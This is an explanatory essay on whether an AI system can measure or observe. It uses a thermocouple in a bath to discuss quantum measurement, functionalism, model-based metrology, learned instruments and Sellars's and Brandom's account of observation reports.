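# Whether an AI system can be an observer: measurement, meaning and the criteria for machine understanding

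## What the question asks: measuring, observing and understanding

An AI system can take data from an instrument, apply a model and report a result. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers disagree about whether it has then measured or observed anything, or whether a person must still give the result its meaning. For example, an engineer might put a temperature sensor in a bath of water and connect it to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model then writes "The bath is at 100 °C."

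Before anyone reads a model's report that a bath is at 100 °C, the water has warmed a sensor, a circuit has turned the sensor's voltage into digits, and the model has turned the digits into an English sentence. Earlier still, people calibrated the sensor and decided that its reading should stand for the temperature of the water and not of the metal tap it rests against. It is less clear whether a person has anything left to do once the sentence is written. Someone may need to read it before it counts as a finding, or to know that 100 °C means the water is about to boil and nobody should get in. Or perhaps the work is finished, and the reader only learns a result that the machine already had.

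### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers that developers tune on huge amounts of text until the model predicts well what comes next. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. It takes in text (many recent models also take images and sound) and produces text, so the sensor's signal has to reach it as digits in its input. In current usage, an AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can query a sensor or switch off a heater, take the result as new input and choose its next step. The textbook definition is much wider and includes even a thermostat. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti, 2026) takes this definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook: an agent is anything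 that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators.

"The AI" in the bath case is therefore ambiguous. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of what it could mean for a machine to understand something, distinguishes a trained system, whose network no longer changes, from an embedded system, the same network with tools or other resources it can use while running. It also allows for distributed systems, in which the network and, for instance, the person who prompts it form one unit, and understanding need not belong to any single part. In the bath case, the network alone has never had any contact with the water, but a sensor gives it a physical connection. If a person must supply the meaning, one could still say that sensor, model and reader measured the temperature together.

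### Two senses of measurement

In everyday science, measuring something means finding the value of a quantity. Philosophers have not settled on a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, though most of them now agree that measuring involves interacting with a concrete system in order to represent it in abstract terms, such as numbers. The result is a claim about the object rather than the instrument, so getting from the digits on a display to "the bath is at 100 °C" requires assumptions about the sensor and its surroundings. The interaction can be quite indirect. The nineteenth-century economist William Jevons measured changes in the value of gold by inferring them from the prices of various goods, using a causal model of the economy and a statistical model of the data.

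In quantum mechanics, "measurement" has a different meaning. It refers to whatever interaction goes with a single definite result. The theory describes a physical system by a state, which gives a probability for every possible result of every experiment. As long as nobody measures the system, its state changes smoothly and predictably under the Schrödinger equation. If one applies that equation to the measuring apparatus too, the system and apparatus generally end up in a superposition, a combination of several results at once. Yet each experiment yields only one result. Textbooks therefore add a rule, the collapse postulate, which says that on measurement the state jumps to the one that corresponds to the value found.

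In *Against 'measurement'* (1990), the physicist John Bell kept these senses apart. He objected to the word "measurement" in the basic rules of quantum mechanics, because the rules don't specify which physical systems can measure, but he accepted its use for work such as measuring the mass of the Z boson. He asked whether the wavefunction of the world had to wait billions of years for a single-celled creature before it could collapse, or a little longer for someone with a PhD. Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz, whose textbook Bell discusses, define measurement as any interaction between a classical object and a quantum one, with or without an observer. By contrast, the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed in 1961 that collapse is a real physical process that occurs when a conscious observer becomes aware of the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *Philosophical Issues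 in Quantum Theory*.

In the bath example, any quantum measurement, on Landau and Lifshitz's definition, is over once the sensor has settled on a reading, before the language model receives any data. At that point, no person or machine has made a claim about the water. A physicist who says that the AI has no part in the measurement and a laboratory manager who says that the AI completes it can both be right, because they are using "measurement" in different senses.

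### Three demands on an observer

People also differ in how much they require of an observer. Some require only that it register a result, others that it interpret the result, and others that it understand or experience the result.

A system needs very little to register something about its surroundings. *Circumveiloped by Obscuritads* (2014), an essay on interpretation in quantum mechanics, counts a young tree in a park as a measuring apparatus for the presence of wind, because the tree visibly sways when there is wind and stands still when there is none, and because its physical interaction with the wind produces this match. Nobody had to design the tree to do this. Relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation on which physical facts hold only relative to some system, is more liberal still and counts any physical system that interacts with another as an observer. By that standard, the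 sensor in the bath has observed the water even without the language model.

Those who find this too generous often add a requirement about what the system does with its input. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) defines a minimal observer by a set of internal states X, a set of inputs Y and a set of outputs Z, with a rule f: X × Y → X that updates the state, a rule g: X → Z that produces the output, and a boundary between inside and outside. The outputs must also change the environment in a way that changes later inputs. A thermostat meets these conditions. The input "cold" puts it in the state ON, which runs the heater, and the heater warms the air that the thermostat senses. An electron fails because it has no internal mechanism that updates on what it senses. The language model in the bath case seems to fail too, despite having far richer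 internal states than a thermostat, because it only writes a sentence, which does not alter what the sensor will read next. It would pass if it were connected to the heater.

To interpret a result is to take it as the answer to a question. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) formalizes this idea by defining the meaning of an apparatus's final state in terms of the question the scientist has in mind and the answer the scientist draws from the reading. It represents both as functions of the state of the universe, because the scientist's brain is part of the universe. This reasoning doesn't seem to require a brain. A machine would fit the definition equally well if it held a question and its answer depended in the right way on the sensor.

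Terris (2026), in *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics*, bases a related requirement on what science needs. An observer must record outcomes, retain the records and relate them coherently across time, because a result that leaves no trace cannot confirm or refute anything. A single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can register an outcome but needs additional memory to do the rest. Premkumar Immanuel (2026), in *Quantum Processes Under Epistemic Constraints*, instead requires that an observer, human or not, be able to use a language, which includes symbols, rules for combining them, and a community of observers who interpret the resulting sentences. Language models can clearly handle the symbols and the rules. It is less clear whether a model belongs to the community that interprets the sentences or only supplies sentences to it.

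The strongest demand is for understanding or experience, which may be two separate demands. Wigner wanted a conscious observer. But Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, argue that people who debate whether language models understand often assume, without justification, that understanding must involve conscious experience. If they are right, a machine could understand what 100 °C means for a bather without having any conscious experience. Philosophers are divided on this. Chen and colleagues mention the suggestion that some understanding requires conscious imagining, as when a scale image of the Sun beside the Earth conveys what the ratio of their sizes alone does not.

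A fair share of the disagreement about AI observers arises because people have different demands in mind. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, holds that AI-based instruments now do inferential work that scientists used to do, such as deciding which patterns in the data matter, but that these systems have no understanding. The two claims are compatible because this work is interpretation, or part of it, and understanding is a stronger demand. The dispute over whether qubits are observers is also partly verbal. *Relative Information, Relative Facts* (2025) denies that a qubit is an observer but allows each of its variables a "perspective", a word that covers much of what others mean when they call any interacting system an observer.

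Part of the disagreement is about more than words. People who agree on a criterion can still disagree about whether a given machine meets it, and sometimes the choice of criterion decides what an experiment has shown. Laux and Cavalcanti point out that when a physical system plays the part of an observer in a quantum experiment, the results bear on the theory only together with an assumption about what suffices for observation. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject the assumption and say that no observer was present.

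### Functionalism, and two kinds of criteria

Whether a machine understands depends on what makes any state a mental state. Functionalism is the doctrine that what a state does, whatever it is made of, determines what kind of mental state it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to how we classify mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice might count as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers a deliberately simple theory of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity may play this role. On this theory, a silicon-based Martian with a state that played the same role would also be in pain. The rival identity theory equates each type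 of mental state with a type of neural state, so it seems to imply that a creature with a very different brain could not share our sensations or beliefs.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. It is easy to confuse with behaviourism, which explains the mind by dispositions to behave and leaves internal states out. Behaviourism has trouble explaining a man who believes it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. His belief shows in his behaviour only in combination with what he wants, which is why functionalists include relations to other mental states. An early version of functionalism modelled the mind as a machine that runs entirely on instructions of the form "if the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ". Two such machines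 can give the same outputs to the same inputs while passing through different states.

This leads to two kinds of test for machine understanding. A functional criterion is based on what a system can do, or on the causal role that its internal states play. A structural criterion is based on how the system is organised inside, in its representations or its physical causes. Chen and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds its answers in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. A scientist who goes by the score will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while one who looks inside will prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. But a performance test could also favour EQUATION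 if it included times missing from the table, for which only EQUATION has an answer.

"Functional" and "structural" each have more than one meaning. Some writers call a test functional when it uses only input and output, as the Turing test does, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. A functionalist in the philosophy of mind means the causal role of internal states, and could deny understanding to a gigantic look-up table that fooled every judge. "Structural" can refer to the organisation of representations, which would survive a move to different hardware, or to physical causal make-up, which might not. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who understands no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, remains a challenge to the view that hardware is irrelevant. The two terms can also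 overlap. Terris describes keeping and relating records as a "functional" role that rests on the structural properties of information and that different physical substrates could realise. An identity theorist who insisted on structure would mean nearly the opposite, that the physical substrate matters.

No agreed line separates causal role from representational structure. A causal role is already a pattern of relations among internal states, which looks a lot like organisation. A world model is usually defined as an internal representation that mirrors some part of the world and is "behaviorally efficacious", and Chen and colleagues ask whether this second condition makes ability part of the definition again. The condition is there because few people would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if the law were encoded in their brain but they kept misapplying it.

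Suppose researchers find a state inside the language model that rises and falls with the temperature of the bath. If that state also influences what the model writes about whether to get in, it can count in the model's favour under both functional and structural criteria. A state that tracks the temperature but has no effect on anything else can meet only the structural criteria, while a tangle of states that produces every right answer without matching anything in the bath can meet only the functional ones.

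## How an instrument's reading becomes a measurement

Suppose the sensor in the bath is a type K thermocouple, two wires of different nickel alloys joined at the tip, and it produces about 3.10 millivolts. One technician looks that voltage up in the standard table and reports 76 °C. A second technician first corrects for the temperature at the far end of the wires and reports 100 °C. The instrument was in the same state both times, so the 24-degree difference comes entirely from how each technician interpreted the voltage.

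Philosophers of measurement call the voltage an indication, meaning the instrument's final state before anyone or anything interprets it. A measurement outcome is the claim about the bath, with its uncertainty, inferred from the indication. The inference needs a measurement model, the assumptions and equations that connect the instrument's state to the quantity of interest.

### Measuring as inference

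The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the shared reference work for the science of measurement, defines measurement as a process of experimentally obtaining one or more values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. "Experimentally" excludes values obtained by calculation alone. "Reasonably" is less clear, because the definition doesn't specify whose reasons count or whether a person has to have them.

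The philosopher Eran Tal gives a more detailed account in his dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012). He argues that measuring a physical quantity means setting up an idealized model of a physical process and estimating one of the model's parameters. The measurer infers a range of values for that parameter from the instrument's indication, using theoretical and statistical assumptions. In the bath case, the model is idealized because it gives the water a single temperature, although the water is probably hotter near the tap than at the other end.

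An older tradition treats measurement as a mapping in which relations among numbers mirror relations among objects, so that larger numbers go with longer rods or hotter baths. Tal denies that mapping the structure of the indications in this way can yield measurement outcomes. For example, the thermocouple produces about 3.10 mV for a bath at 100 °C in a room at 25 °C, but about 3.29 mV for a bath at 90 °C in a room at 10 °C. The cooler bath gives the higher voltage, so the indications don't even put the baths in the right order until a model accounts for the room's temperature.

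Outcomes depend on models, but model-based accounts don't let people get any outcome they like by picking a suitable model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these accounts require coherence, which means that the model's assumptions have to fit background theory and the outcomes have to agree across different instruments, environments and models. The report of 76 °C meets neither requirement. It is inconsistent with what physicists know about thermocouples, and a mercury thermometer in the same water would give a different reading.

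### Channels and spaces of possibilities

Some metrologists instead compare an instrument to a communication channel. The object's state is the input, the instrument encodes it in an internal signal, and the reading is the output. One can then put a number on how much a reading y reveals about a state x:

log [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of the state before the reading and p(x | y) is its probability afterwards. If sixteen temperature bands were equally likely before the reading and only one is possible after it, the reading conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits about which band the temperature is in.

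This is useful for comparing instruments and for studying noise, but it doesn't distinguish between the two technicians, who received the same signal through the same channel even though one of them decoded it wrongly. The measurement scientists Ludwik Finkelstein and Luca Mari proposed a way to account for this difference. Information theory could supply the syntax of measurement, and the theory of how numbers map onto objects could supply its semantics. Mari also pointed out a limit to the analogy between measurement and communication. An engineer testing a telephone line can know exactly what message was sent, but nobody can know the exact temperature of a bath independently of measuring it, so there is no original to compare the reading with.

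Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, also thinks of measurement as gathering information, but he gives theory a larger role. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, explains that for van Fraassen a measurement locates an object in a "logical space", the range of possible states that a theory specifies for objects of that kind. For temperature, the space is a line. The outcome is a region of the line rather than a point, and it represents the bath adequately only if the theory coherently explains how the possible readings reflect the possible states. The object must also already belong to the theory's domain. Mari, in *Measurement*, gives the example of the Moon, which no test could locate on a scale of reading comprehension because it has no such ability.

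Tal and van Fraassen agree that a theory or model is needed to connect an instrument's indication to a measurement outcome. They differ mainly in emphasis. Van Fraassen focuses on the general theory that supplies the possibilities, and Tal on the simplified model of a particular instrument in a particular room. Neither view obviously requires the model to be in a human head at the moment of measuring. A model in a computer could also make the connection, provided that it relates the voltage to temperature and not merely to another number. A person's role is even smaller on the channel view.

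### From 3.10 millivolts to 100 °C

A thermocouple responds to the difference in temperature between its tip and the far end of its wires, the reference junction, so its table has to specify the reference junction's temperature, normally 0 °C. Burns, Scroger and colleagues (1993) published the tables for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Temperature-electromotive force reference functions and tables for the letter-designated thermocouple types*. Ripple (1999) reproduces them in *NIST ITS-90 Thermocouple Database* and notes that one American and one international standards organisation have adopted the underlying functions.

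If E(T) is the voltage that the table lists for temperature T, the voltage V from a thermocouple whose reference junction is at temperature T_ref is

V = E(T) − E(T_ref)

The table in *Type K Thermocouple* lists the voltage E as 1.000 mV at 25 °C, 3.100 mV at 76 °C, 4.096 mV at 100 °C and 4.138 mV at 101 °C.

1. Choose the quantity. "The temperature of the bath" is vague, because the water at the surface and the water at the bottom may differ. Metrologists count this vagueness as a source of uncertainty in its own right. Here the quantity is the temperature of the water around the tip, after stirring.
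2. Model the instrument. The equation above is the core of the model. It also assumes that the wires match the standard alloys, that the tip has reached the temperature of the water and that the voltmeter itself adds no voltage.
3. Calibrate. Someone puts the thermocouple and a trusted reference thermometer in the same water at several temperatures, and notes how far the voltages depart from the table. Suppose that they find no departure worth correcting.
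4. Correct. The reference junction is in a room at 25 °C, so the voltage is lower than the table assumes by E(25 °C). Adding this back gives 3.100 + 1.000 = 4.100 mV.
5. Infer. 4.100 mV lies 0.004 mV above the entry for 100 °C, and one degree is worth 0.042 mV here, so the temperature is about 100.1 °C.
6. State the uncertainty. Suppose that the wires are good to within 2 °C, that the room thermometer is good to within 0.5 °C and that the voltmeter is good to within 0.005 mV, or about 0.12 °C. If every value within those limits is equally likely, one divides each limit by √3 and adds the results as squares. The standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation, comes to about 1.2 °C.
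7. Judge whether the result is credible. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, so this bath should be boiling or very nearly so. If the surface is still and people are sitting in the water, something is wrong with the measurement.

Step 4 adds voltages rather than temperatures because the voltage doesn't rise evenly with temperature. Adding the 25 degrees to the naive 76 °C would give 101 °C, which is almost a degree too high. An error of one degree in the room temperature also causes an error of about one degree in the bath temperature. For example, if the room was really at 26 °C, the corrected voltage is 4.141 mV and the bath is at about 101.1 °C.

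Step 3 raises an older problem, because checking a thermometer requires already knowing the temperature, which itself requires a thermometer. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ernst Mach noted that different liquids expand at different rates when heated, and asked which of them expands evenly with temperature. He thought the question had no answer until people agreed on a standard liquid. Tal contrasts this view with the work of the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, who describes a slow process of mutual correction. People started from rough feelings of hot and cold, built crude instruments that mostly agreed with those feelings, and then used the instruments to correct the feelings and to design better instruments. The choice of air as the standard substance in the mid-nineteenth century was more than a convention, because scientists based it on experiments showing that some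 substances gave more reproducible results than others.

Today a technician can rely on metrological traceability, an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference such as the definition of a unit, somewhat as a causal chain links a word to the thing it names in causal theories of reference. The thermocouple in the bath was compared with a laboratory thermometer, that thermometer with a better one, and so on up to a national standard. Each comparison adds some uncertainty. Because of this chain, someone in another country can use the figure of 100.1 °C without knowing anything about the technician.

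### Who or what does each step

A fixed program, a learned instrument, an AI agent or a person could carry out the same seven steps. A fixed program applies equations that a programmer wrote, while a learned instrument applies a mapping from indication to outcome that an algorithm fitted to training data. The table describes what each of the four typically contributes.

| Step | Fixed program | Learned instrument | AI agent | Person |
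|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the quantity | Nothing; the programmer chose it | Nothing; whoever labelled the training data chose it | Can turn a goal, such as a safe bath, into a quantity to measure | Sets the goal and usually names the quantity |
| Model the instrument | Holds an equation | Holds a fitted mapping, often with no separate equation for the sensor | Can look up, write or replace the equation | Decides which influences matter, or which data to train on |
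| Calibrate | Stores the constants | Relies on labelled examples | Can run the comparison if it controls the equipment | Supplies a trustworthy standard |
| Correct | Adds 1.000 mV if the programmer included this | Corrects for influences that varied in the training data | Can ask for the room temperature and add a missing correction | Looks for influences that nobody modelled |
| Infer | Searches the table | Computes an output from its inputs | Can calculate or call a program | Can do it by hand |
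| State the uncertainty | Applies a formula | May produce a range or a confidence score | Can list the sources and combine them | Decides which sources belong on the list |
| Judge credibility | Flags values outside preset limits | May flag unfamiliar inputs | Can check against other evidence, such as a camera image of the water | Accepts or rejects the result and answers for it |

In the middle rows, it matters little whether a person or a program does the work. Looking up 4.100 mV in a table is the same task for both, and the program makes fewer mistakes. The differences between them matter more when the conditions change.

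Suppose an engineer trains a learned instrument on thousands of pairs of voltages and bath temperatures, all from a laboratory at 25 °C. It learns to report 100 °C when the voltage is 3.10 mV, without needing any information about a reference junction. If the instrument is then moved to a boiler room at 40 °C, a bath at 100 °C produces 4.096 − 1.612 = 2.484 mV, and the instrument reports about 85 °C. A fixed program with the same 25 °C built in would make the same mistake, but an engineer who read its code could find the number 25 and see what it was for. In the learned instrument, the assumption is spread over the fitted numbers, and nobody wrote it down.

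An AI agent could notice the problem. If a camera shows the water boiling while the calculated temperature is 85 °C, the agent can consider what would explain the mismatch, ask for the temperature of the boiler room and change the conversion. This would revise the measurement model, which neither the fixed program nor the learned instrument can do while in use. The algorithm that trains a learned instrument already does part of this, since it selects one mapping from very many, though people choose the data and the kind of mapping beforehand. Designing a new instrument goes further, because the designer must decide what the readings will stand for. *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (Nature, 2026) suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science.

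If an agent revising the model in this way expects 100 °C, it could adjust the correction until it got that result, which would then be no evidence about the water. Particle physicists face this risk too when they tune a simulation on the same data they will use to infer a particle's mass. Boge, in *Models*, describes one proposal for avoiding it, which is to tune the simulation only on features of the data that hardly depend on the mass. The equivalent in the boiler room is to put a second thermometer at the reference junction. Its reading doesn't depend on the bath, so the agent can use it to correct the model without assuming the bath's temperature. People are also prone to this mistake and can avoid it in the same way.

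### Instruments that learn

The engineering society IEEE describes machine learning as routine in measurement systems. It is less clear how well such systems preserve the fidelity of measurements, which Hafifah, Marini and colleagues (2026) give as the reason for their review of thirteen studies on AI in experimental physics.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, shows one way the usual tests can miss a problem. She took a public dataset of readings from air-quality sensors and trained two simple linear models to infer the air temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors. Because sensors drift, she trained both models on an early stretch of the data and tested them on a later one, after a gap. By the usual standards the models were interchangeable. They had similar errors, their stated uncertainties were about equally reliable, and they deteriorated similarly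 when she added noise to their inputs. But their answers differed by up to a few tenths of a degree, in a pattern that depended on the temperature.

Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. Suppose that m₁ and m₂ are any two models that the same training procedure could legitimately have produced, and that φ₁ and φ₂ turn a raw observation o into the inputs that each of them uses. The measurement is stable if, for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

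m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

Testing a single model cannot establish this, because it is a relation between models. She argues that when two legitimate models disagree systematically, the quantity being measured is not well defined, so one shouldn't ask which model is right. In her view, their outputs are useful predictions rather than measurements.

This conclusion seems too strong for her own example. The models' typical error was on the order of a degree, several times larger than their disagreement, so a metrologist could say that they agree within their uncertainties. Ordinary thermometers also disagree in patterns that depend on temperature until someone calibrates them. Žliobaitė requires physical instruments to agree only "up to calibration and noise", and it would be fair to allow a learned instrument the same. Her experiment does support a weaker but still important claim, that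 a good score on test data doesn't show that a learned instrument will keep tracking the same quantity when conditions change. Calibration can correct disagreements only under the conditions in which someone has checked for them.

In her other paper, *AI in Science*, Žliobaitė asks what learned instruments do to the line between an instrument and an agent. Her argument has roughly four premises:

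1. Turning data into evidence takes inferential work, such as separating signal from noise and deciding which features of the data matter.
2. Scientists used to do this work, while instruments carried out procedures that scientists had fixed in advance.
3. Learned instruments now do some of it, because the training data and the fitting procedure settle which features count.
4. Doing this work doesn't require intentions, understanding or agency in a strong sense.

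She concludes that the line blurs, although the instrument has not become an agent. By the time the scientist receives the results, many decisions about evidence have already been made, often by toolmakers who know little about the subject. With a classical instrument, uncertainty limits what the scientist may conclude from an outcome, but with a learned one, doubts about the training data are also doubts about whether the output is the intended kind of outcome at all.

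The second premise overstates the contrast between older instruments and learned ones. A digital thermometer that corrects for its own reference junction performs an inference that a technician once did by hand, and it does so without machine learning. On Tal's account, every measurement outcome rests on inference. Learned instruments differ from earlier ones because nobody has stated the assumptions behind their inferences, which makes those assumptions hard to check.

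The fourth premise is plausible for the systems Žliobaitė has in mind. A network that turns voltages into temperatures has no goals, and calling it an agent would explain nothing. An AI agent that questions its own correction is a harder case. Žliobaitė holds that judging whether a result deserves belief remains a human responsibility, because scientists can justify and defend the claims they put their names to. This argument conflates the ability to assess evidence with being answerable for the assessment, and an agent could have that ability without being answerable. It shows the ability to some degree when it rejects 85 °C because the water is boiling. But if a bather gets burned, people will blame whoever installed the system, even if the agent reasoned about the evidence better than any engineer would have.

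### Is applying a model only computing?

Someone might accept all of this and still hold that the AI measures nothing, because it only calculates. The argument could go like this:

1. To measure a property of an object, one must compare the object, directly or indirectly, with a standard, under the conditions that hold at the time.
2. The AI system in the bath case only receives digits and applies a model to them.
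3. Applying a model to digits is computing.
4. Computing a value is not measuring it.
5. So the AI system does not measure the temperature of the bath.

The first premise comes from Mari, who wants to distinguish measurement from computation and from opinion. He requires a result to be object-related, meaning that it reports how this object compares with standards, and subject-independent, meaning that different people in different places can interpret it in the same way. Traceability helps meet the second requirement. An expert's opinion may be more accurate than a measurement with a cheap instrument and still be an opinion. Both requirements seem reasonable, and the thermocouple meets them through its calibration.

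The second premise is true of the neural network alone but not of the network together with its sensor. The premise is also true of a technician in another building who hears "3.10 millivolts" over the telephone and looks up the answer. If receiving only digits disqualified the network, it would disqualify her too.

One can grant the third premise. The fourth is true of computing on its own, and Mari's example shows its limit. Multiplying a speed by a duration gives the length of a path. Someone who takes the speed and duration from a textbook exercise has only computed the length, while someone who measured both on the actual journey has measured the length indirectly, using the same multiplication.

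Boge reports a distinction by the philosopher Wendy Parker between three kinds of measurement. In direct measurement, one assigns a preliminary value from an indication without explicit calculation, as when reading a length off a ruler. In derived measurement, one calculates a value from directly measured ones using reliable principles. In complex measurement, one combines several direct or derived results to get a more informative one. The corrected temperature of the bath is a derived measurement, because it is calculated from a voltage and a room temperature using an equation. A calculated result can still be a measurement. Otherwise, the average of five ruler readings would not be one, and nobody could have measured the mass of the top quark, a particle that decays within about 10⁻²⁵ seconds and that no instrument could weigh directly.

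The conclusion doesn't follow, because a step can be computing and also be part of a measurement. But carrying out such a step doesn't by itself make something a measuring instrument, and Boge thinks people often assume that it does. One of Parker's examples is a cold thermometer in a very small cup of hot tea. The thermometer cools the tea, so its reading must be corrected to find how hot the tea was before, and a computer simulation can supply the correction. Parker holds that the simulation's result can then be a measurement outcome. Boge objects that the measured object must cause the changes in a measuring instrument. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who foresees a system's states and sets a dial by hand to match them. The dial would always be right, but it would still be a poor measuring device. He thinks a simulation has a similar defect, because any unexpected behavior would come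 from an error in the program or the hardware rather than from the tea.

Boge's test gives a more favourable result for the AI in the bath than for a free-standing simulation. If someone pours in cold water, the voltage and the reported temperature both fall, so an unexpected output can be due to an unexpected change in the water. This result applies to the whole chain, from the sensor's tip to the reported sentence. Boge would still place the network on the inferential side of that chain, which fits the terms above, since they count 3.10 mV as an indication but not 100.1 °C.

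With a language model, one has to check that the chain is intact. A model without a sensor that answers "about 40 °C" because most baths are around that temperature is offering an opinion, even if it happens to be right. A model with a sensor might ignore the digits and do the same. One can test for this by changing the voltage and seeing whether the answer changes with it. If the model gives different temperatures across runs for the same voltage and room, it fails Mari's requirement of subject-independence. If it passes the voltages to a program that applies the standard table, it can meet both of his requirements, though much of the credit then belongs to the program and the people who calibrated the sensor.

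It isn't always clear whether a procedure counts as measurement. Meteorologists estimate past weather at places without a weather station by finding a simulation that fits the measurements from nearby. Parker puts this procedure as a whole on a spectrum with ordinary measurement. As measuring comes to depend more on computation, it gets harder to specify how much contact with observation a procedure needs to count as measuring. Tal calls this the problem of observational grounding. The same question arises when an AI system, or a person with a pencil, estimates the temperature of the bath at noon from readings at eleven and one o'clock.

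Boge also objects that the researchers, not the computer, draw the inferences in a computer-aided measurement. He doesn't believe that digital computers running simulations are thinking beings, and unless they are, he argues, it is only a metaphor to say that they infer anything. If he is right, and if the same goes for language models, then the thermocouple and the AI can together produce a good value without anything in the bathroom having inferred it. But this objection depends on a view about thinking, and no longer on the difference between measuring and computing. For Tal, a measurement outcome is a knowledge claim. A fixed program that prints "100.1 °C, standard uncertainty 1.2 °C" meets the same requirements for measurement as an agent that writes it, so meeting them doesn't show whether either one applies the concept of temperature or only produces the words.

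## When a reading becomes an observation report

When the bath gets hot, a thermostat switches off the heater, and a person with a hand in the water says "That's hot." Both respond to the water, but only the person seems to have made a claim about it. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave an account of this difference in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". His account offers a way to ask whether a machine that writes "The bath is at 100 °C" has applied the concept of temperature or only produced the words.

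### A response and a concept

Sellars's essay is hard to follow, and many people know its argument through a later philosopher, Robert Brandom. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom restates the argument by describing observation as a combination of two abilities. An observer must reliably respond differently to different things, and must do so by applying concepts.

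Iron, thermostats and land mines all respond reliably to their surroundings. Iron rusts in some environments and not in others, so in a very thin sense it sorts environments into two kinds. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might say this exactly when a person would. Brandom grants that the parrot and the person share a reliable response, and that nobody could know anything about the world without such responses, but he denies that the parrot has reported anything.

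The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". A person who reports something red knows, at least in practice, what follows from the claim, what would justify it and what it excludes. Similarly, someone who applies the concept of temperature to the bath can tell that 100 °C is hotter than 90 °C, that bubbles would support the claim that the bath is at 100 °C and that floating ice would count against it.

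Children seem to acquire the two abilities at different times. If a two-year-old says "The house is on fire," adults usually won't take this as a claim, because the child doesn't know what would follow from it or what would be evidence for it. They may well take a five-year-old seriously and ask her how she knows and what they should do.

Adults can also have the response without the concept. Brandom supposes that a trainer could get him to put all the Toltec pottery fragments in a pile labelled "ping" and all the Aztec fragments in one labelled "pong". Replacing the labels with "Toltec" and "Aztec" wouldn't give him those concepts. He would be a measuring device for pottery, and someone else would have to draw conclusions from his sorting. Many learned instruments are in this position. An engineer could replace the output "100 °C" with a nonsense syllable without changing anything else in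 the network.

### The physicist and the mu-meson

Sellars calls observation reports noninferential, because the observer doesn't work them out from other claims. A person who sees a red apple normally just says that it is red. But the report's content still depends on inference, since it wouldn't mean "red" if the speaker could draw no conclusions from it. For this reason, Brandom thinks no language could consist only of observation reports.

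Noninferential reports can be about things invisible to the naked eye. Brandom's example is a physicist looking into a cloud chamber, a sealed container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. With enough training, the physicist can look at a hooked trail and immediately report a mu-meson, now called a muon. The response depends on a reliable chain of events, from the particle to the trail to the image on the physicist's retina. Brandom holds that the report is about the particle, not the trail or the retinal image, because of the concept the physicist applies. Calling something a mu-meson implies that it is much smaller than a finger, but calling it a hooked trail doesn't.

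If a colleague doubts the report, the physicist can fall back on the safer claim that there is a hooked trail and infer the particle from it. Brandom argues that this doesn't turn the original report into an inference, because people can justify a claim in ways that played no part in how they arrived at it. This account also means that what counts as observable can change. When astronomers first proposed Pluto to explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit, they could only infer its existence. Better telescopes later let them report it directly, although Pluto hadn't changed.

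This is compatible with the model-based view of measurement, on which every measurement outcome is inferred from an indication. That view is about what a measurement claim depends on, while Sellars's is about how a person reaches the claim. A technician who reads 3.10 millivolts, adds a correction and looks up the total has inferred the temperature. A colleague who has used the same display for years might glance at it and say that the bath is about to boil. Her claim depends on the same measurement model, but she didn't make the inference, so only she has observed the temperature in Sellars's sense.

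An AI agent that writes out each correction before giving its answer resembles the technician, while a network that goes straight from voltage to temperature is more like the colleague. The agent works more carefully but has the weaker claim to be observing, because it infers the temperature. An inference can still be as well supported as an observation, or better supported.

### Why instruments might not observe

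Sellars's account suggests an argument that no instrument observes anything:

1. To observe that something is so, one must make a claim or form a judgment in direct response to it.
2. Making a claim requires mastery of its inferential connections to other claims.
3. An instrument has no such mastery.
4. So an instrument doesn't observe.

On this view, a thermometer's reading has meaning only for the people who draw conclusions from it, like the parrot's noise.

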